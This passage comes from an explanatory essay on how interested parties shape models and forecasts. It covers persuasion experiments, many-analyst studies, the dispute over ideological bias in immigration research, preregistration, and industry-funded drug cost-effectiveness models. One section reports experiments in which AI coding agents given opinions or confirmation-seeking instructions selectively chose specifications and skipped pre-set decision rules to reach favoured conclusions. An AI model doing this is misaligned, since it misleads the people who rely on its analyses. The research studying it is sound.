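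Their running example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one rate governs all five start-ups, which is the true model in this example, the estimate for the sixth is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur proposes instead that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count, which gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. The observed history has a probability of 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. The investor invests because the entrepreneur's model, though false, fits five times better.

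Much of that advantage comes from choosing the break after seeing the results. The change could have come after the first, second, third or fourth start-up, and an investor who averaged over all four would find that "something changed" fits only about 2.3 times better than "nothing changed". Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't make this correction, and that they judge a model on its fit without considering how plausible it was beforehand. They also assume that audiences can't come up with rival models on their own and don't distrust a model because an interested expert proposed it. But even an investor who distrusted interested parties enough to demand that their models fit three times better than the alternative would accept the entrepreneur's model.

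A persuader has to choose between a model that fits the known data very well and one that moves the audience a long way, because a model that makes the data unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. Nobody can persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Extra data don't necessarily help the audience, since a longer history gives a persuader more places to say that something changed.

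Even this limit is missing for the rail line, because the three population curves fit the census counts equally well and the mayor can choose the one with the highest total. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) adds a warier audience to this literature, one that accepts a claim that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every other possibility. Two census counts rule out none of the curves, so this audience would not accept any ridership forecast.

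Making the persuader speak before seeing the data doesn't fully protect the audience either. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses a persuader who doesn't know what the audience will observe and supplies several ways of interpreting it in advance, so the audience has a model that fits whatever happens. The mayor, for example, could offer one theory in which a busy first year shows strong demand and another in which an empty first year shows that riders are still finding out about the line.

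### When rival persuaders don't help

An obvious remedy is to add a second persuader with the opposite interest. Courts rely on this, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* acknowledges that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. If each side holds facts that the other would like to hide, competition reveals them. A rival consultant who had seen the agency's failed runs would publish them.

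Competition works much less well when both sides have the same facts and disagree about what they mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that it encourages persuaders to overfit, because a rival can beat a loosely fitting model with one that fits better. Suppose a rival tells the investor that special circumstances made each of the five start-ups' outcomes inevitable. This model fits the history perfectly, so the investor learns nothing from the history and goes back to the initial estimate of 50%. An expert who wants the audience to hold accurate beliefs is often better off proposing an untrue, overfitted model that happens to produce those beliefs.

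It isn't enough for somebody to state the truth, either. True models of noisy processes leave a lot unexplained, so a false model that reads a pattern into the noise will often fit the data better. Persuaders also have an advantage when their conclusions are close to what the audience already believes, and debate between persuaders may leave each listener roughly where they started. If all the persuaders favour the line and disagree only about how large the stations should be, their debate won't expose a weak ridership forecast.

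### Do people discount interested models?

Several experiments have tested these assumptions. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) paired online participants as financial advisers and investors. Each pair saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that its chief executive had changed once during that time. The adviser sent the investor a model with three numbers: the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. Investors earned more for estimating the current success rate accurately. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high, and a third if it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

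In one version, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, advisers had no information that the investors lacked, and everybody knew it. A fully strategic investor would have ignored the adviser's message, but investors still moved towards what their adviser wanted them to believe. Advisers also adjusted the two numbers that did not affect their pay, so that the number that did would fit the history better. For example, an adviser paid for optimism would tend to give the previous chief executive a lower success rate.

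The experimenters then gave investors a choice between the human adviser's model and a computer's. In one round the computer sent the true model, and investors still chose the human's 49% of the time. That figure includes advisers who were paid for accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often deceptive advice succeeds. In later rounds, the experimenters kept the computer's claim about the current success rate the same and changed only how well the rest of its model fitted the data. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's model when the computer's fitted well. Advisers also made somewhat less biased claims when they competed against a better-fitting model.

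Three further versions tested ways to protect investors from advisers who knew the true model. In one, investors learned which way their adviser was paid to steer them. In another, they were asked to write down their own model before hearing the adviser's. In the third, the adviser couldn't see the company's history and so couldn't tailor a model to it. None of these changes measurably reduced investors' average error, which was about 15 percentage points in the original version and moved by less than one point in each of the others.

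Investors who knew their adviser's interest, however, were much less swayed by it. Without disclosure, investors' errors were about 9 points larger when advisers lied than when they told the truth, and disclosure cut that gap to about 5. But roughly 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict of interest were truthful, and investors who distrusted those seem to have done slightly worse, though that effect was not statistically significant. So people do discount a model once they know its author has an interest, but they can't tell which of these models deserve it. A record of the author's other runs would help with that more than a statement of the author's motives.

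When advisers have no extra information, an investor would lose little by ignoring them completely, so this version is a cleaner test of disclosure. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) registers such a test with a planned 720 participants. Some investors learn their adviser's incentives, and others are also explicitly warned that advisers may bias their messages and have no additional information. The registration contains the design but no results.

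Barron and Fries also compared a bare claim with the same claim plus a supporting model. On average, the model made no difference. A badly fitting model made the claim up to about 3 points less persuasive than the bare claim, and even the best-fitting model brought investors less than a point closer to the adviser. Adding a model to a confident claim may therefore increase its persuasive power less than critics fear, at least among strangers who can see the data.

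Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested how people weigh models when no interested party is presenting them. They showed participants two models, one of which had generated a signal, and told them what each implied, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each model. About a third of the answers put all the weight on the better-fitting model, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume. Another 12% put it all on the worse-fitting one, mostly by mistake. Only 8% matched the Bayesian answer, which weights both models by how probable each has become. Choosing the best fit remained the most common rule even when participants could choose a third model that gave the Bayesian prediction. No one was trying to persuade the participants, so neglect of rival models doesn't depend on a persuader's skill.

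Complexity probably makes this worse. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, asked participants to value a company when either of two models might be right. When the models were complex, participants acted as though they were certain which was right, although their stated beliefs still reflected doubt. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) found that more people prefer complex models than simple ones when choosing between explanations of data. Forecast models in AI strategy are far more complicated than anything in these experiments, and their readers can seldom judge the fit. But those readers can look up an author's record and read critics, which the participants could not do in online sessions of about half an hour.

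A reader who discounts the model properly might still be influenced by its story. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but false stories had a substantial one. If that holds for forecasts, a treasurer who correctly discounts the mayor's model from 63% back to 32% may still picture the crowded platforms.

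## Experiments on analysts' freedom to choose

The rail agency's specifications were invented. Researchers have run experiments to find out how much freedom real analysts have to make different choices, and whether they use it to reach the answer they prefer. Most of these experiments involve analysing existing data rather than forecasting.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated thousands of psychology experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so a test at the usual 5% threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. They gave the simulated researcher four common freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures, adding ten people per group if the first test failed, adjusting for gender or not, and dropping one of three treatment groups. Each freedom alone produced false positives in 8% to 13% of the experiments, and all four together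 did so in about 61%. With all four, a significant result is at most 1.6 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't, compared with at most 20 times at a true 5% rate. They also ran a real experiment and used the same freedoms to reach the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

The simulation doesn't show how often researchers do this. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recalled that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to get a significant result. They wrote that everyone thought of this as something like jaywalking, until the simulations suggested it was "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

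Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that researchers can produce this kind of false positive without deliberately searching for one, even if they run only one analysis, when the data influenced which one they ran. Suppose the rail agency surveys residents and notices that people under 30 seem keen on the line. It tests that one difference, finds it significant and reports it. If pensioners had seemed keen, it would have tested pensioners instead and had an equally good explanation ready. Although the agency ran only one test, its chance of finding something to report was far above 5%.

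### Many teams, one dataset

Several groups of researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question to see how much analysts differ when nobody is trying to mislead. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). The teams disagreed about, among other things, which player characteristics to adjust for.

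Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. No two teams processed the scans the same way, and on average about a fifth of them disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. Many teams reported different results despite having similar intermediate brain maps, so part of the disagreement arose late, when teams chose how to define each region and how strong a response had to be to count.

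*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes an experiment by Menkveld and colleagues in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about how well a financial market works. The differences between teams' results were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis, so a reader who saw only one team's confidence interval would have badly underestimated the overall uncertainty.

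Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The teams first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries that had found no effect, then extended it however they thought best, using international surveys from 1985 to 2016. They could choose which programmes, countries and years to include, and whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals per year). About a tenth of the estimates implied that a one-point rise in the immigrant share lowers support by 7 percentage points or more. Another tenth implied that it raises support by 5 points or more. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

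Some of this spread comes from teams estimating different quantities. A team that measures the stock of immigrants is answering a slightly different question from one that measures arrivals. Some of the spread may also come from mistakes. Neither explanation makes a single published estimate safer to rely on, because the reader sees only one team's interpretation of the question.

### Did attitudes to immigration steer the results?

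Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Breznau and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread of results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined those answers and reached the opposite conclusion.

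They had usable results from 71 teams, with 158 researchers and 1,253 regression models. They called a team anti-immigration if any member had answered 1 or 2 (nobody answered 0), and pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6.

| Teams | Number | Average effect of immigration on support (percentage points) | Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | Blind referees' score |
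| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +1.4 | +2.7 | −0.33 |

Adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline widens the gap between the two extremes from 3.3 points to about 8.5 (standard error 3.1). Among anti-immigration teams, 11.9% of estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% among pro-immigration teams.

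The 2022 analysis included the researchers' attitudes and their modelling choices in the same regression. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of attitudes, because attitudes influence results through those choices. Suppose the mayor's supporters tend to choose the exponential curve. If you compare supporters and opponents only among analysts who chose the same curve, support for the mayor will seem to make no difference.

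The five choices that seemed to matter most were whether to combine the survey questions into one index, whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants, whether to use a multilevel model (one that treats each country and year as a group of respondents), whether to include every available country, and whether to use the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected effect for each combination by averaging all the estimates that used it, then compared the combinations that the two kinds of team had chosen. The expected effects differed by 5.8 points, or 68% of the full gap of 8.5. With a different way of measuring attitudes, the share is 54%.

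The 68% is weaker evidence than it seems. If only one team used a combination, the combination's expected effect is that team's average, so the calculation attributes the team's whole result to the combination, whatever caused it. According to Borjas and Breznau, only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected effects, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. In these cases, the calculation is least able to separate the choice from the team that made it.

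Other participants had refereed each design without knowing whose it was or what it had found, and they gave moderate teams the highest scores. Borjas and Breznau suggest that strong opinions on either side may lead to weaker designs. They also say that referees might prefer conventional designs, and that the unconventional ones could be closer to the truth.

They also don't claim that anyone cheated. One explanation they offer is that researchers have limited time and stop when they find a result that makes an appealing story. The data can't confirm this, because nobody recorded the models that the teams tried and dropped. There were also only nine anti-immigration teams, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular views from the organisers, who could see their answers.

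Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but disputed the conclusion. They say that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines. The regression compares teams only within the same discipline category, so a team that is alone in its category drops out of the estimate. This effectively removed four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl put those teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they kept the original coding but used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

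*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, on the blog Stats and Society, adds detail from the comment. Without the discipline controls, attitudes and estimates have almost no relationship. Of the 84 models that Auspurg and Brüderl ran, 81 showed no significant effect, and the other three were the original model and two close variants. A reader of the post pointed out that libertarians sometimes favour immigration because it might *reduce* support for welfare programmes, so it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

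In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to change their conclusions. They defend the discipline controls by arguing that sociologists and political scientists learn different methods, which could mask the effect of attitudes. In *The new rule in economics*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Andrew Gelman noticed that the original paper marked results as significant at p < 0.10, and that a table in the reply did so at p < 0.20. Some of his readers answered that 0.10 is normal in economics, but none defended 0.20.

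The critics seem to have the better case, because an effect that depends on how someone grouped the teams' disciplines can't support a strong conclusion. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule the effect out, and the raw difference is in the predicted direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that defensible choices can produce very different answers, but weak evidence that the researchers' politics determined those choices.

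A randomised experiment provides cleaner evidence that expectations affect checking. Economists gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at a large international organisation. A simple mistake produced an expected result for some applicants and a surprising one for others. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake if the result was surprising. *Against the Bottom Line* warned about such uneven checking, which leaves behind errors that favour the expected answer.

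### Giving AI analysts an opinion

Experimenters can't assign political views to researchers at random, but they can easily do so with AI agents by changing one paragraph of the instructions and keeping everything else the same.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse the immigration data and three other questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. They gave each agent a paragraph stating what it believed, told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, and told none of them which result to report. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, then chose one of its 100 models to report.

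Agents with opposite opinions got almost the same results in the first round, but their results diverged after that, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model. For immigration, the final estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points between human teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

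According to the logs, two agents found nearly the same small negative effect in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent accepted it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries had probably distorted it and added more controls. Either reaction would look sensible in a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of 160 final reports. Human experts read a sample of 40 reports, and in 31 cases most of a report's readers agreed that it was sound.

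The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the 2.8 points come from the same contested experiment that Borjas and Breznau analysed. An AI agent may also treat a stated belief as a hint about what the user wants, whereas most people don't form their political views by guessing what someone else wants.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to two other AI agents. Adding an anti-immigration opinion moved the average estimate by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation over 20 runs with each agent. They then gave a blunter instruction, to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates again moved little, but the share of runs in which the agent concluded that immigration reduces support rose from 10% to 90% for Claude Code and from 15% to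 25% for Codex.

Claude Code reached this result mainly by not setting a decision rule in advance. Under neutral instructions, it set one in about half of its runs, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When it was instructed to confirm the hypothesis, 12 of its 20 plans contained no rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support of the hypothesis. It rarely loosened a rule it had already stated.

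The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Miao and colleagues compared agents that had opposite opinions, and measured the single model that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents that had an opinion with agents that had none, and averaged all the models that a run produced. If the bias is mostly in what an agent selects or emphasises, averaging all the models would hide it. The experiments also used different versions of the AI models, which may account for some of the difference in results.

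Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three questions, including the red-card one, and specified exactly which quantity to estimate. Results still ranged widely, so different readings of the question can't account for all of the spread. Describing the hypothesis to the agents as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, much smaller than that of asking them to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and the most openly confirmation-seeking ones.

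An AI auditor rejected over half of the confirmation-seeking runs and fewer than a quarter of the others. So an auditor who can read the full record of an analysis catches a lot of motivated work. But the results of the runs that passed still leaned the same way.

### Showing all the choices

If the choices matter this much, an analyst can publish the results of all of them. A *multiverse analysis* runs every defensible combination of choices. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which choices produced it. For the rail line, the estimates would run from 18,900 trips to 54,900, and the marks would show that none of those assuming a flattening population curve reaches 40,000. The agency's published figure of 43,900 would be the second highest of nine.

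Miao and colleagues suggest a number for how unusual a reported result is, which they call the *m-value*. It is the share of defensible analyses at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled to allow for both directions. Two of the nine rail specifications give 43,900 or more, so

m = 2 × 2/9 ≈ 0.44

which isn't unusual. They had AI agents build a set of 4,392 specifications for the immigration question, of which 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of these results covered a range almost three times as wide as the typical confidence interval of one analysis.

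Judged against this set, 13.5% of the human teams' results fell in the most extreme 5%, as did 40% of their statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that humans try things the agents don't, since a narrow comparison set makes ordinary human work look extreme. Only about 80% of the human specifications used methods that also appeared in the agents' set. In Gao and Xiao's finance experiment, AI agents also explored a narrower range of choices than human teams.

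A few choices often account for most of the spread in analysts' estimates. Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents estimate, among other things, how fast trading in a large American fund had grown. The estimates varied a lot, and 95% of that variation came from whether the agent measured trading in dollars or in number of shares. Readers who know this can decide which measure they care about instead of which agent to trust.

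Gao and Xiao then used AI agents to run multiverse analyses on ten published papers, at a cost of tens of dollars each. In one paper, every valid specification matched the published direction of the effect, but only 30% were statistically significant. In another, 22% matched the direction and none were significant. Five of the ten papers made robustness claims that their own data didn't support.

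A specification curve can only include the choices that somebody thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work were missing from the fixed list they had prepared, and that one of the missing choices changed the conclusion. The share of qualifying specifications also depends on which ones the analyst includes. If the agency added a second flattening curve, with the land filling up at 200,000 residents, that share would fall from three in nine to three in twelve without any new evidence about the city.

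In the dispute over immigration attitudes, for example, Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, at p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found an effect in 3 of them. Both sides published a multiverse analysis but disagreed about which specifications to include.

### Fixing the choices in advance

The best-known comparison of results before and after researchers began registering outcomes in advance comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, after researchers had begun to register the main outcome publicly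 in advance, two (8%) did.

Ordinary heart care also improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to beat the comparison group, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether drug-company funding or the use of placebos could explain the drop, and neither seemed to. Most tellingly, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, some of those outcomes might have become the main one, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how many.

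Psychologists have gone further with the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist and agrees then to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

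That 52-point gap combines at least three effects. Registration removes some of the researchers' freedom to search for a supporting analysis. The journal's promise prevents it from rejecting a paper because the result was negative, and removes the researchers' reason to leave the paper unpublished. Researchers may also choose this format for doubtful hypotheses, including attempts to repeat findings they already distrust. The gap is therefore too large as an estimate of the effect of analysts' flexibility alone.

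A plan doesn't stop people from adding to it either. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the human teams in the immigration study reported 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied.

Physicists often use *blind analysis*, which hides the answer but leaves the analyst free to adjust the method. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the spin of muons (heavier relatives of electrons) turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team shifted the experiment's clock by a small, secret amount. The analysts could examine the data, compare methods and fix errors, but they couldn't tell whether their result agreed with theory or with an earlier experiment. In 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished, they learned the secret number and found that their result matched the earlier experiment.

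The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of why such precautions are needed. Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the correct value. Feynman thought that experimenters who got a figure far above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got a figure close to it looked less hard. The job applicants checked for coding errors in the same selective way. But some later experimenters may have shared a source of Millikan's error, such as an inaccurate value for the viscosity of air, so the gradual rise doesn't prove that anybody was biased.

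### From data analysis to forecasts

A forecaster probably has more freedom than the analysts in these experiments. The immigration teams had large surveys that ruled out most of the alternatives, so their estimates clustered around zero. The rail agency has only two census counts, which fit all three of its curves, and no outcome yet to check its forecast against.

Some of these remedies also apply to forecasting. A forecaster can publish the functional form and the sources of the parameters before running the model, promise to release the output whatever it is, and afterwards list every specification tried. The promise to release the output may matter more than publishing the plan, because an unwelcome forecast is easy to withhold.

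Blinding is harder. The rail model multiplies three numbers, so anyone who wants 40,000 trips can tell without running it that a higher rail share raises the total. A computer could add a secret number to every output, but the agency would still know this. Blinding should work better with a simulation so complicated that its builders can't guess the effect of each input. Some AI forecasters have tried setting parameters without looking at the results.

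Agreement among forecasters deserves the same suspicion. Written peer review barely changed the spread of estimates among Gao and Xiao's agents, but the spread collapsed after the agents read the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. If forecasters who read each other's models converge on similar dates, a reader can't treat each model as independent evidence for those dates.

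Some experiments have given several modellers the same forecasting problem. *We Gave Four Good Pollsters the Same Raw Data. They Had Four Different Results* (Cohn, 2016) describes how The New York Times sent four pollsters its interviews with 867 likely voters in Florida. Their estimates ranged from Clinton ahead by four points to Trump ahead by one. The pollsters had made different decisions about who was likely to vote and how to weight the sample. Their results differed by as much as five points, even though estimating the current race is easier than forecasting.

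Published election forecasts show the same thing less clearly, because forecasters don't all start from the same inputs. In 2024, *Movements in the prediction markets*, also on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, attributed nearly all of the difference between the headline probabilities of two well-known models, Silver Bulletin and FiveThirtyEight, to Silver Bulletin's adjustment for the temporary rise in the polls that candidates tend to get after a party convention. The post called that adjustment questionable, but a reader who thinks it's right would prefer Silver Bulletin's forecast.

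The closest match to a many-analyst study comes from epidemiology. Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked modelling teams to project the effects of different reopening strategies in a mid-sized American county during the COVID-19 pandemic. The seventeen models' projected numbers of infections differed widely, but their rankings of the strategies largely agreed. If this holds more widely, a post-hoc model's ranking of options is more trustworthy than the dates or quantities it produces. But some of the agreement may have come from shared assumptions about how the disease spreads, and AI forecasters share assumptions too.

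The epidemic modellers were trying to help officials decide, so the experiment didn't test whether their opinions about reopening affected their projections. To test that, researchers would have to record what modellers expect before giving them the inputs, as Breznau and colleagues did with attitudes to immigration, and keep the models that the modellers discard.

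## Policy models and the decisions they were built to support

The epidemic modellers had no stake in which reopening strategy came out best, but many people who build models for governments work for an organisation that does, such as the company that sells the drug, the agency that wants the railway or the service that wants the new weapon. In some of these fields, researchers have compared interested parties' models with independent ones, or with what happened afterwards. These comparisons give an idea of how biased such models are when money depends on them.

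### How to move a cost-effectiveness ratio

In many countries, a drug company has to submit an economic model before a public or private insurer will pay for a new medicine. Health economists measure the benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year of illness as less. The main output is a ratio:

cost per QALY gained = (C_new − C_old) / (E_new − E_old)

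*C* is the average cost per patient and *E* is the average number of QALYs. "Old" refers to the *comparator*, the alternative the modeller compares with the new drug. A low ratio means good value, and American analysts have most often used $50,000 per QALY as the limit.

The choice of comparator alone can decide whether a drug passes. Suppose a new drug costs $60,000 per patient and gives 3 QALYs, an older drug costs $30,000 and gives 2.5, and care without either drug costs $10,000 and gives 1. The new drug costs an extra $25,000 per QALY gained compared with no drug, which passes, but $60,000 compared with the older drug, which fails. A company can therefore get below the limit by leaving out the older drug, without misstating anything about its own product.

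The time span a model covers matters because a drug's costs often come early and its benefits late. In *Economic evaluation of first-line nivolumab plus cabozantinib for advanced renal cell carcinoma*, a Chinese study of a kidney cancer treatment, the main estimate is $292,945 per QALY. If the model stops after five years, the estimate rises to $473,856, because those years contain 95% of the extra cost but only 59% of the extra QALYs.

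Trials usually end while many patients are still alive, so the modeller also has to choose a curve to estimate how long the rest will live. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service should fund. According to *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data*, every NICE cancer appraisal from 2011 to 2017 involved this kind of extrapolation. On average, modellers extrapolated from 2.9 years of evidence to 25.2 years.

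Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, explain that the standard curves differ in whether they assume the risk of death stays constant, rises, falls or changes direction once. Like the rail agency's population curves, they can all fit the known data well and then diverge. When NICE appraised the drug pembrolizumab for cancer of the oesophagus, its committee found four approaches credible. Their estimates ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 extra QALYs per patient, and the cost per QALY was twice as high under the least optimistic approach as under the most optimistic. In *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women*, the cost-effectiveness ratio rises from £8,864 to £18,372 or £36,769, depending on the curves.

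This freedom doesn't always change the conclusion. *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib*, a study of liver cancer treatment in China, reports results for 625 combinations of survival curves. The results ranged from about $117,000 to $205,000 per QALY, all above the study's cost-effectiveness limit.

### Who paid for the model

Bell, Urbach and colleagues (2006), in *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies*, collected 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 cost-effectiveness ratios. The median ratio was $13,083 per QALY in industry-funded studies and $27,400 in studies with other funding. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, did a similar analysis of studies published between 1976 and 2021. Both teams adjusted for factors such as the disease and the country.

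| | Bell and colleagues | Xie and Zhou |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies | 494 | 8,192 |
| Share with industry funding | 18% | 30% |
| Odds ratio for a result below $50,000 per QALY | 3.2 (1.8 to 5.7) | 2.06 (1.82 to 2.33) |
| Odds ratio for a result below $100,000 per QALY | 3.3 (1.6 to 6.8) | 2.95 (2.52 to 3.44) |

The odds ratios compare industry-funded studies with the rest, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 2 makes the difference sound larger than the percentages do. In the newer data, 78% of industry-funded results were below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% of the others. Among studies of treatments that worked better and cost more than the alternative, industry-funded cost-effectiveness ratios were 33% lower, which would reduce a ratio of $60,000 per QALY to about $40,000.

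Xie and Zhou also split the studies into those that calculated the ratio from one trial's patient records and those that used a model. Industry funding made no significant difference in the 860 trial-based studies (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.74 to 1.68), but the odds ratio was 2.16 (1.90 to 2.46) in the 7,332 model-based ones. Xie and Zhou point out that trials have to be registered, while modellers choose inputs from many sources and project far into the future. One would expect this pattern if most of the bias enters through the modeller's choices.

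Scoring a model's quality doesn't seem to reveal the bias. Xie and Zhou found it in studies with middling and high scores, but found no significant bias in the 837 studies with the lowest scores. Ngo's 2025 conference abstract, *A Comparative Assessment of ICER-Sponsored Versus Pharma-Sponsored Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, compared 15 pairs of models. Each pair covered the same drug, with one model by a company and one by an American institute that reviews drug prices. Both groups had a median quality score of 90, but the cost-effectiveness ratios within a pair differed by anywhere from less than 1% to 4,268%.

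Neither large comparison can establish that sponsors distort models, because sponsored and unsponsored studies mostly examine different products. Bell and colleagues noted that companies may never bring an economically unattractive product to market. A company might also pay for studies of only the drugs it expects to do well, which would lower its ratios even if every model were unbiased. Unfavourable studies may also go unpublished, which would make the published average too favourable without any one study being wrong.

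### Two models of the same product

Comparing two models of the same drug rules out the explanation that sponsors have better products. For many appraisals, NICE received one model from the manufacturer and another from a university group it had hired. Miners, Garau and Fidan (*Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, 2005) could compare the two in 27 appraisals. The manufacturer's cost-effectiveness ratio was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four.

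Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, then looked at which of the four numbers in the ratio caused the gap. Manufacturers put a higher cost on their own product than the academics did in only 9 of 32 appraisals, and credited the comparator with more benefit in only 7 of 29. The two groups did not differ significantly on how well the new product itself worked. Much of its advantage came from the manufacturers' lower estimates of the comparator's benefit. The researchers had also hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices, but gave up because the two models in each appraisal were structured so differently.

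A Canadian review process avoids that problem. A panel of independent health economists takes the manufacturer's model, changes the assumptions it finds doubtful and produces a low and a high estimate. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 such reviews of cancer drugs.

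| | Manufacturer | Panel, low estimate | Panel, high estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost per QALY (Canadian dollars) | 134,241 | 166,382 | 365,018 |
| Drugs below $100,000 per QALY | 25 | 16 | 4 |

The two sides mostly agreed about costs but not about how much patients would benefit. The most frequent complaint, in 50 of the 73 reviews, was that the model covered too long a time span, and the panel shortened it in 49 of those. Some models had patients surviving for 30 or 40 years, which the panels considered clinically implausible. In the NICE comparison, manufacturers and academics used similar time spans. But that study covered all kinds of treatment, and survival after the trial matters more for cancer drugs than for most others.

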